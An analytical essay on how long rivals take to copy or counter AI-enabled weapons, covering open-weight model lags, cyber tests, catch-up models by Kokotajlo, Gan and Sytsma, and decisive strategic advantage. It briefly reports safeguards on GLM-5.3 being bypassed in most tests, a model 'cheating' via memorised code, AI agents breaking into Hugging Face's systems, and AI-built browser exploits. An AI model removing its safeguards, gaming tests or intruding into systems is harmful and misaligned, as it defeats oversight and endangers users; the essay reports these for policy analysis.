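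A lag in AI matters less for a weapon that takes a long time to build. Suppose that the leader's AI designs a new missile, that factories need two years to make enough of them, and that the rival finds out after one year. If the rival's AI is six months behind, by then it is already better than the AI that designed the missile. The rival still has to work out a design and build factories, but it does not have to wait for better AI. A cyberattack consists mostly of software, which the attacker can use as soon as it is ready, so a six-month lag could be most of the follower's delay. (Both examples assume that the lag stays constant, though faster research might change it.)

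### Measuring the lag

Among followers, open-weight AI models are the easiest to measure. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model and run it. The strongest models have mostly been closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights and let customers use the models only through a service the developers control. Any state with enough computers can run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match closed ones is roughly the longest a well-equipped rival has to wait.

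Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available with the best models of any kind on earlier dates, and found the last date on which the best model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. The comparison was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

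The measured lag depends on how the scores are compared. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of 18 November (153.5). On the scores alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But the two models' margins of error overlap widely, so a lenient comparison could treat Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as equals and find a shorter lag. Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

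Another method measures the lag from the date when any closed model first reached the open model's score. Using a different combined index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched a model 3.4 months older. On the same day, the best closed model scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. This kind of lag shows how old the follower's abilities are, but not how long it will need to reach the leader's current level.

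The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed comparison for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also warns against using the results, which cover only cyber skills, to infer a lag in other abilities.

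AISI would not predict whether open models could repeat the much larger jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about four months, but other tests suggest longer ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) scores GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks run by the security company Irregular. Irregular had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which came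 out eight months before GLM-5.3.

Lyptus Research estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trailed the best closed models by the same 5.7 months. If both figures are right, open models could handle cyber tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could handle.

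Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of whether AI can reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. This is closer to physical engineering than most tests. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

| Test | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
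| General index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter comparison) |
| Another general index, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tasks, 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Cyber tasks, by length, published in 2026 | The Decoder | 5.7 months |
| Cyber tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–5 months |
| Simulated network attack, mid-2026 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
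| Cyber index, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Simulated attacks, October 2026 | Help Net Security | About 8 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly between Epoch AI's two measurements. AISI's cyber lag shrank, but later cyber measurements were longer again. Companies release models every few months, so a single release can move the lag by a month or two in either direction.

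### How followers catch up

Followers learn a lot from what leaders release and publish. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama-3-405B was the first open model to match OpenAI's GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the first capable open model of that type. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, as the United States had shown with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

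A copied model can do well on tests without being useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made closed models profitable. By that standard, R1 resembled the Ukrainian fibre-optic drone that appeared a week after the Russian one. Both showed that copying was possible long before the copies were much use.

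Catching up also gets cheaper with time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one that had cost American firms roughly $100 million, although Abiri adds that its total development cost was probably much higher. He also reports that developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023, up from 44 percent in 2022. Evidence that leads are short supports his argument that countries should not give up safety rules to gain one, but the cost figures come from other researchers.

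Followers can also use distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to the leader's model and training their own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in their training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes because they rarely know what data a company used. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

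Staff also carry knowledge between companies. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their first degrees in China, Abiri reports, and many researchers change jobs often. Employment contracts can stop them from passing on particular secrets, but not from using their general skills. The tacit knowledge that makes a stealth fighter hard to copy is spread among thousands of engineers, many of whom work under military secrecy, whereas AI researchers work in a commercial market where a rival firm can offer them more money.

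Theft could close the gap fastest. Model weights are a computer file, so a thief has a perfect copy and needs only the chips to run it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs had described the bomb. The cases Abiri cites are milder. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers, leaked online, and other developers built many new models from them. In the same year someone broke into OpenAI's systems and exposed details of how the company developed its AI.

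Stealing a model usually gains a thief only months, because an open model of similar ability tends to appear in that time. If the lag is four to eight months, the theft saves about that long. The thief also has to steal again each time the leader improves its model, unless it learns the leader's training methods. Stealing a model that its developer had kept secret would save much more time, and such a theft might go unnoticed for years, as John Walker's spying did.

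### Why the real lag may be longer

Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because the leading companies don't always release their best models. If, for example, a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, the real lag would be seven months. But followers also test their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag.

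Some developers restrict who can use their models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. An open-weight developer cannot do this, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. In their Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in that finding, though AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. A rival government therefore gets nearly the full ability of an open model, but often only a limited version of a closed one.

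Unequal computing power is probably the most important reason for caution. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and argues that this has not produced a lasting lead. In the public ranking he cites, where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But such a ranking compares single models, and a research programme might run thousands of copies at once. If two countries have the same model and one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many copies. Computing work that takes the leader a month would take the follower ten months, provided the work divides neatly between copies and nothing else holds it up.

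Cheaper models make up for some of this. In AISI's simulated attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's much weaker V4-Pro. These are list prices, which include profit, so they are only a rough guide to the computing each model needs.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to Abiri, Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, using computing power through the cloud and speeding up their own chip development. As with Soviet uranium, these restrictions may delay China without stopping it.

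Test scores can also overstate how close a follower is to the leader. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Help Net Security reports that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in publicly available code, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had also seen this in closed models, so memorisation probably inflates everyone's scores more than it hides the gap between them.

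The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI notes a small error that makes the lag look longer than it is, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. There isn't enough public evidence to calculate the combined size of all these effects. But even if they doubled the lag to about a year, it would still be much shorter than the twelve years China took to field its answer to the F-22.

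### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software flaws are the best current test of AI as a countermeasure. These are mistakes in a program that attackers can use to break in and defenders can repair. Both sides need the same skill to find them, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both. The outcome depends on who gets the model first and how quickly users install the repairs.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let trusted organisations use Mythos Preview before anything comparable was on sale. These organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had roughly that long to find the flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. The number of flaws found doesn't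 show how many they fixed in time.

A published repair can help attackers, because anyone can study it to find the flaw and then attack users the repair has not yet reached. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only what was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12.

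Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a repair becomes public just after one update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it fixes, users are exposed for about five days before the next update. Some repairs take longer to reach users because they go through a test version first. Developers could shorten the exposure by keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

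The Firefox result is serious, but it has limits. The project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments, and a similar sum spent on attacking Chrome produced no working attack. The team reported one of the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release of Firefox. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. He also thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to find and repair flaws. The disclosures came two months after GLM-5.3, which is consistent with open models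 helping attackers, but equally consistent with defenders using closed models to find flaws that had existed for years. A rush of disclosures could therefore be part of making software safer, if users install the repairs quickly enough.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

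Both may be right about different organisations. A company with skilled engineers can repair its own systems within hours, and a browser can update itself. A hospital may depend on a supplier for each repair and may have to keep its equipment running in the meantime.

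## Does faster research lengthen the leader's advantage or shorten it?

The lags measured so far come from research at roughly its present pace. If AI speeds up science a great deal, a rival six months behind will lack far more discoveries than it would today, but its own AI will also help it catch up. One writer argued in 2019 that faster progress could make a lead of a few months decisive, then explained in 2021 what was wrong with that argument.

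### Why a lead of months might be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He disputed the conclusion that people who quoted it usually drew, which was that nobody could dominate because progress would be gradual and rivals would always be close behind.

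He first claimed that a 30-year technological lead would have let one great power conquer the world at several points in the last 300 years. He thought, for example, that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years of it takes three years, so a three-year lead should be decisive. If it runs 100 times faster, a lead of under four months should be. Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of argument with his comparison to the 1991 Gulf War.

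Critics had told him that no project could get that far ahead without out-researching the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project publishes or hides its discoveries and can use everything that others publish. The project with the most hidden discoveries then has the most knowledge, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to dominate.

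Kokotajlo's historical comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it imagines all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910, with its factories, trained army and stocks of weapons. A country whose research is 30 years ahead has only the knowledge and still has to build the weapons.

He also overstates the value of a shorter lead. He says that if leaks narrowed the lead to six months, it would still equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

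### The ideas lead and the clock-time lead

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew one step of the argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had assumed that a project could keep a lead of up to three years while everyone's research accelerated. He now thought he had confused the ideas lead, which is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, with the clock-time lead, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position.

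Suppose that the leader has 300 ideas the follower lacks, and that the follower gains 100 ideas a year from all sources. The clock-time lead is three years. If everyone's research then runs ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and makes up the same 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 hidden ideas. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Whether the leader can build up such a stock depends on how much progress the two sides share. In Kokotajlo's model, a project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has. If every project hides everything, the leader and the follower move along the same exponential curve, with the follower a fixed time τ behind. When the leader has *I* ideas and its stock grows at rate *g*, the ideas lead is

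*I* × (1 − e^(−*g*τ))

This gap grows as fast as *I* does, while the clock-time lead stays at τ. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway by the same ramp, three seconds apart. The front car accelerates first, so the distance between the cars grows, but the front car is still three seconds ahead when both are on the motorway.

If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and 90 percent come from public discoveries, the car comparison changes. A strong wind now pushes both cars equally and supplies most of their acceleration, so the distance between them grows only slightly. If that distance stays at about 30 metres while they speed up from 10 to 30 metres a second, the front car's lead falls from three seconds to one. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching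 a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the ideas lead instead. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and admitted that his model was rough on this point. In a military contest, the ideas lead affects how much better the leader's weapons are, while the clock-time lead affects how long the rival has to face them.

In the example, the choice of measure makes little difference. If all progress is hidden, a three-year lead grows to 3,000 ideas, or 30 years of progress at the old pace, and the original argument works. If nearly all progress is shared, the leader is still only about 300 ideas ahead, and the follower can catch up in months. So the argument depends mainly on how much of its progress the leader can keep secret.

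Kokotajlo notes that a company that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them loses income and may fall behind rivals that sell theirs. A government can fund secret research through taxes, so it can keep its discoveries secret for longer. He also reports that Christiano doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead but thought that a major power could. Kokotajlo himself guessed that having 30 percent of the strategically important research when the acceleration began would probably be enough for a single company to gain a decisive advantage, but he gave no evidence for that number.

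### Do secrets leak faster when research does?

Another commenter replied that research might speed up much more than leaks and spying do, since those depend on people and institutions. If the leader makes 100 secret discoveries a year and each leaks after two years, it has 200 secrets at any time. If it makes 1,000 a year and they still take two years to leak, it has 2,000. Its lead in ideas has grown tenfold, and its lead in time is still two years.

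Kokotajlo made nearly the same argument in 2019. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments, though he was not very confident. He also thought that a single project could keep secrets better than a whole economy such as Britain's, where spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out early industrial blueprints and know-how despite laws meant to keep the technology at home. In 2021 he still thought that slow leaks made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure that they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the clock-time lead.

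The reply assumes that each secret leaks separately, after its own delay, but the history of espionage does not fully support this. The Walker ring gave Moscow continuing access to American naval messages, so Moscow would have learned secrets faster if the messages had come faster. Someone who steals an AI model's weights likewise gets everything the leader has trained into the model up to that day. In both cases a single breach yields more when research is faster, even if breaches are no more common.

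Using stolen knowledge also takes time. Soviet physicists had material on the early American hydrogen bomb design for years before they found that it would not work. A follower with good AI could probably shorten this delay by testing a stolen design faster, just as AI speeds up the leader's research.

### A model of the follower's progress

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a follower's own research and its learning from the leader into one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wants to know how long two rival states could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, but the equation applies to any race with a leader and a follower. Let *F* be the leader's level of AI capability and *B* the follower's. Each month the follower gains

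own research + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to others, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. In the main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and δ is 10.6 percent. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

If the leader halts, this follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months, halve it again in the next six and a half, and never quite finish. The follower's own research has to cover the last stretch. If that research advances at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

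ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Gan then gives the follower more computing power and less diffusion, keeping it six months behind.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 |

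The follower with equal computing power needs less than six months to repeat the leader's last six months of work because computing power has grown in the meantime. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. If both sides were halted for a year, the main scenario's follower would then need only 8.6 months to reach the point where the leader had stopped. After a two-year halt, it would need 5.7 months. The gap in capability would stay the same during the halt, but the lead in time would more than halve over the two years.

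A country that mostly imitates is therefore easier to stay ahead of than one with strong research of its own. The Soviet bomb project fits this pattern, since the physicists who used Fuchs's reports already knew the subject well.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other values to fit them. None of these figures is an estimate of how far behind China or anyone else is. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, a lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly.

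Better secrecy also delays the follower less than one might expect. Halving δ lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead, for example by restricting its access to chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### How much does a faster leader gain?

Gan also works out what happens if the leader keeps going at a steady speed *v*. The gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where the leader's monthly progress equals the follower's research plus diffusion. The follower is then moving at speed *v* too, so it needs (*v* − *a*)/δ*v* months to reach the leader's present position. This can be written as

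clock-time lead = (1 − *a*/*v*) / δ

This last step goes slightly beyond Gan's paper but uses only its equations. If δ is 10.6 percent and the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's, the clock-time lead is 0.5/0.106, or about 4.7 months. If both sides become ten times faster, *a*/*v* doesn't change and the lead is still 4.7 months, though it contains ten times as much progress. This is Kokotajlo's result for the two cars. If δ also doubles because knowledge spreads faster, the lead falls to about 2.4 months.

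If only the leader becomes ten times faster, *a*/*v* falls to 0.05 and the lead rises to about 9 months. That is a large relative gain, but further speedups would add little, because the lead cannot exceed 1/δ, or about 9.4 months. As the gap widens, the follower has more to learn from the leader, so diffusion speeds up.

This limit assumes that the follower absorbs a fixed share of any gap, however large, which is doubtful for some weapons. China, for example, could not turn stolen F-22 data into a reliable engine. δ is probably fairly high for AI models, since followers have stayed within about four to eight months of the leaders, but it is probably much lower for stealth aircraft or quiet submarines. If δ were 1 percent, the limit would be 100 months.

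### When a lead feeds on itself

In Gan's model, diffusion always pulls the follower towards the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, allows for a lead that grows by itself. It models two economic blocs that compete after AI has become able to do any human job. One bloc starts with better AI, and the model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware.

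Two of these gaps, in the quality of AI and in how widely it is used, can widen each other. A bloc with better AI puts it to more uses, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Suppose that each gap on its own would shrink by about 20 percent a year. If every 100 points of either gap add 10 points a year to the other, the follower eventually catches up. If they add 30, both gaps grow. In general, the gaps grow when the product of the two feedback rates exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinking (0.3 × 0.3 against 0.2 × 0.2 in the second case). So the leader can pull away even while its knowledge spreads to the follower.

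The leader can also extend its lead if its AI speeds up its own AI research. Sytsma sets the upper limit for this effect by assuming that only the leader has automated AI research and that the follower can't obtain a quarter of the resulting extra software progress. Kokotajlo's correction casts doubt on assumptions like the first. If the follower automates its research a few months later, the leader gets that head start but not a permanently faster growth rate.

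A hardware shortage can help either the leader or the follower. A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which gives the follower time. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, the shortage holds back only the follower. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A follower that is short of chips may therefore stay short for years, even if it can copy the leader's software within months.

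Across a wide range of assumptions, Sytsma's simulations produce convergence in some cases and growing dominance in others. They do not show which is more likely, because Sytsma had to guess the ranges of several of the most important feedback rates, which have no historical precedent. The study also covers national income, not weapons. A richer country can afford more weapons, but income gaps that open over five or ten years come too late to decide a contest that lasts months.

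### Physical work and the window of advantage

Neither Kokotajlo's argument nor Gan's model includes the time it takes to build anything. To include it, divide each task into research, which AI speeds up, and physical work, which it does not. Physical work here covers manufacturing, testing, delivery and training crews. If a task now takes *T* months, physical work is a share *p* of it, and research becomes *s* times faster, the task will take

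*T* × [(1 − *p*)/*s* + *p*]

Engineers use the same rule, called Amdahl's law, when they divide computing work among many processors. The task can never be more than 1/*p* times as fast, however large *s* becomes. A task that is half physical work can become at most twice as fast, and one that is 80 percent physical work at most 1.25 times as fast.

The window of advantage is the shorter of the rival's two lags (copying or countering) minus the leader's fielding time, so the new formula applies to each of these times. Suppose that AI makes the leader's research ten times faster and the follower's five times faster. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a leader with four times the follower's computing power would have this two-to-one ratio in speed. Suppose also that copying stays slower than countering, so the window is the countermeasure lag minus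 the leader's fielding time.

Suppose a hardware weapon has a countermeasure lag of 12 months, half of it physical work, and a fielding time of 18 months, 80 percent of it physical work. If non-physical work runs five times faster for the follower and ten times faster for the leader, the follower's countermeasure takes 12 × (0.5/5 + 0.5) = 7.2 months and the leader's fielding takes 18 × (0.2/10 + 0.8), or about 14.8 months. The window moves from −6 months to about −7.6, slightly worse for the leader.

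Suppose a software weapon again has a countermeasure lag of 12 months and a fielding time of 2 months, but physical work makes up only 10 percent of each. Faster research cuts the countermeasure lag to about 3.4 months and the fielding time to about 0.6, so the leader's window shrinks from 10 months to about 3.

| Case | Countermeasure lag (months) | Fielding time (months) | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
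| Hardware, no speed-up | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Hardware, leader 10× and follower 5× | 7.2 | 14.8 | −7.6 |
| Hardware, leader 10× only | 12 | 14.8 | −2.8 |
| Software, no speed-up | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Software, leader 10× and follower 5× | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Software, leader 10× only | 12 | 0.4 | 11.6 |

These numbers are made up to show how the formula behaves and do not describe a real weapon. The formula assumes that the two kinds of work do not overlap, that AI speeds up all research equally, and that both sides have this speedup from the first day.

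The window shrinks even though the leader's research speeds up twice as much as the follower's, because the follower saves more months. Each side saves *T* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*s*) months. In the software case the follower saves 8.6 months and the leader 1.6, because the leader had only two months of work. The window there would grow only if the follower's research sped up by less than about 18 percent. In the hardware case the follower saves 4.8 months and the leader 3.2, because most of the leader's work is in factories.

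A larger gap in computing power changes this less than one might expect. Abiri reports an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Under the square-root assumption, if the leader worked at 10 times its old speed, the follower would work at about 3.2 times its old speed. The hardware window would be −6.9 months and the software window 4.2 months.

A delay in getting good AI helps the leader more. Suppose the follower works on the software countermeasure at the old speed for its first six months, while it waits for an AI as good as the leader's present one. It finishes six months' worth of the research in that time and the rest in about one more month. After the physical work, it has a countermeasure at about 8.2 months, and the window is 7.8 months instead of 3. The measured lag in AI models would hurt a follower most when the countermeasure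 is software. For hardware, the same delay cancels the whole benefit of the follower's faster research, but the window is still −2.8 months.

### What would open a window for hardware?

Faster research by itself cannot open a window in the hardware example. Even if research took the leader no time, it would need 14.4 months of physical work to field the weapon, while a follower with no AI could counter it in 12. The leader would also need faster factories, which Aschenbrenner expects AI to provide. If the follower's research is five times faster but its physical work is not, the leader's factories would have to work slightly more than twice as fast to open a window. If physical work speeds up equally on both sides, the leader's factories would have to work more than ten times as fast.

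The war in Ukraine suggests that factories are the harder part to speed up, since production held back both Russia's jet-powered drones and the Ukrainian interceptors built to stop them.

If the leader builds in secret until only three months of production remain, its hardware window is 9 months without any speed-up in research. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the follower's five times as fast, the window shrinks to 7.2 − 2.5, or about 4.7 months. Faster research nearly halves the window because, once the leader is three months from finishing production, most of the remaining research is the follower's.

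### Shorter windows, but more of them

The formula covers one weapon at a time, but a leader with faster research can also invent the next one sooner. Suppose each new software weapon takes 24 months to develop, with physical work again making up 10 percent. Without AI, the leader has a 10-month window every 24 months, so it has an unanswered weapon about 42 percent of the time. With research ten times faster, it has a 3-month window every 4.6 months, so each window is shorter but the leader is ahead about 65 percent of the time. If the follower gained no speed, each window would last longer than the wait for the next weapon, and the follower would never catch up.

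This favours the leader only if the follower needs a separate countermeasure each time. One software repair can close several routes of attack, and a rival that expects a stream of attacks may disconnect its most important systems. The leader also has to keep finding new ideas at the same rate. A commenter on Kokotajlo's correction pointed out that later discoveries in a field tend to be harder than early ones, so the leader might slow down. The commenter also noted that software becomes a strategic threat only once it leads to some capability outside software.

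For example, a cyberattack that blinds an enemy's radar for three months helps only a leader whose aircraft are ready to attack during that time, as British bombers were over Hamburg. If the leader still had to build the aircraft, the radar would be working again long before they were ready.

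## Could AI produce a weapon that rivals cannot counter?

Rivals found some way to counter most of the weapons in the earlier contests, although at sea the Soviet Union took more than a decade. Several writers expect superintelligence to be different. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that a country can fall behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. He does not think this would work against superintelligence, because billions of automated scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

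Aschenbrenner takes the 1991 Gulf War as a guide to the result. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. But the coalition had already built its advanced weapons, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply the leader's weapons. He thinks the leader could also destroy a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and vast numbers of tiny drones to sabotage the weapons.

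His claim that a lead of months might be enough rests on a different idea. AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time, and the first superhuman systems might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. Slow weapons production is no objection to this version, because hacking hardly requires factories.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A leader with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue other countries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but could not stop nuclear retaliation. A leader with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape retaliation, perhaps because it could locate every submarine in the ocean. They write that such an advantage might last for years or indefinitely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a side with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals'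 AI development, so its lead would increase the time rivals need to copy or counter its weapons as well as speed up its own work.

None of these writers describes a particular weapon and shows that no countermeasure to it could work. That would be a lot to ask, since they expect superintelligence to invent things nobody has thought of, but without such an example their claim is hard to test directly. It is easier to ask what would have to be true for such a weapon to exist, and whether a leader could count on it.

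### How sudden would the jump have to be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power extremely fast or in a single leap, and also undermined nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or step in to stop the project once they saw where it was heading. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but the argument for a race depends on the same two conditions.

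It is uncertain how far ahead the leader must be. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of levels. A leader with very advanced AI could plausibly dominate a rival with today's AI yet fail to dominate one a single level behind. The leader might have to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Followers are now four to eight months behind in public models. That lead would amount to decades of progress only if research ran dozens of times as fast as it does now and the leader kept all of the gain to itself.

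Both sides of the argument accept that, with today's security, a large lead would probably not survive. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at about level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It does not expect quick fixes to get them to four or five. Aschenbrenner largely agrees. He thinks China could easily steal the key methods, or the models themselves, unless American companies improve their security very soon. The two sides differ on whether companies will fix this in time, and AI might help by finding and repairing weaknesses.

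A very fast leap is also risky for the leader. The faster AI improves itself, the less time anyone has to check that it still does what its owners want. A leader that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use, however far behind its rivals were.

### Would cheaper weapons be enough?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more specific case that does not depend on superintelligence. In AI Frontiers in June 2026, he argues that cost is the main obstacle to a disarming strike, which would destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. The attacker would need large networks of satellites to find the weapons, and interceptors to stop any that survived. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce.

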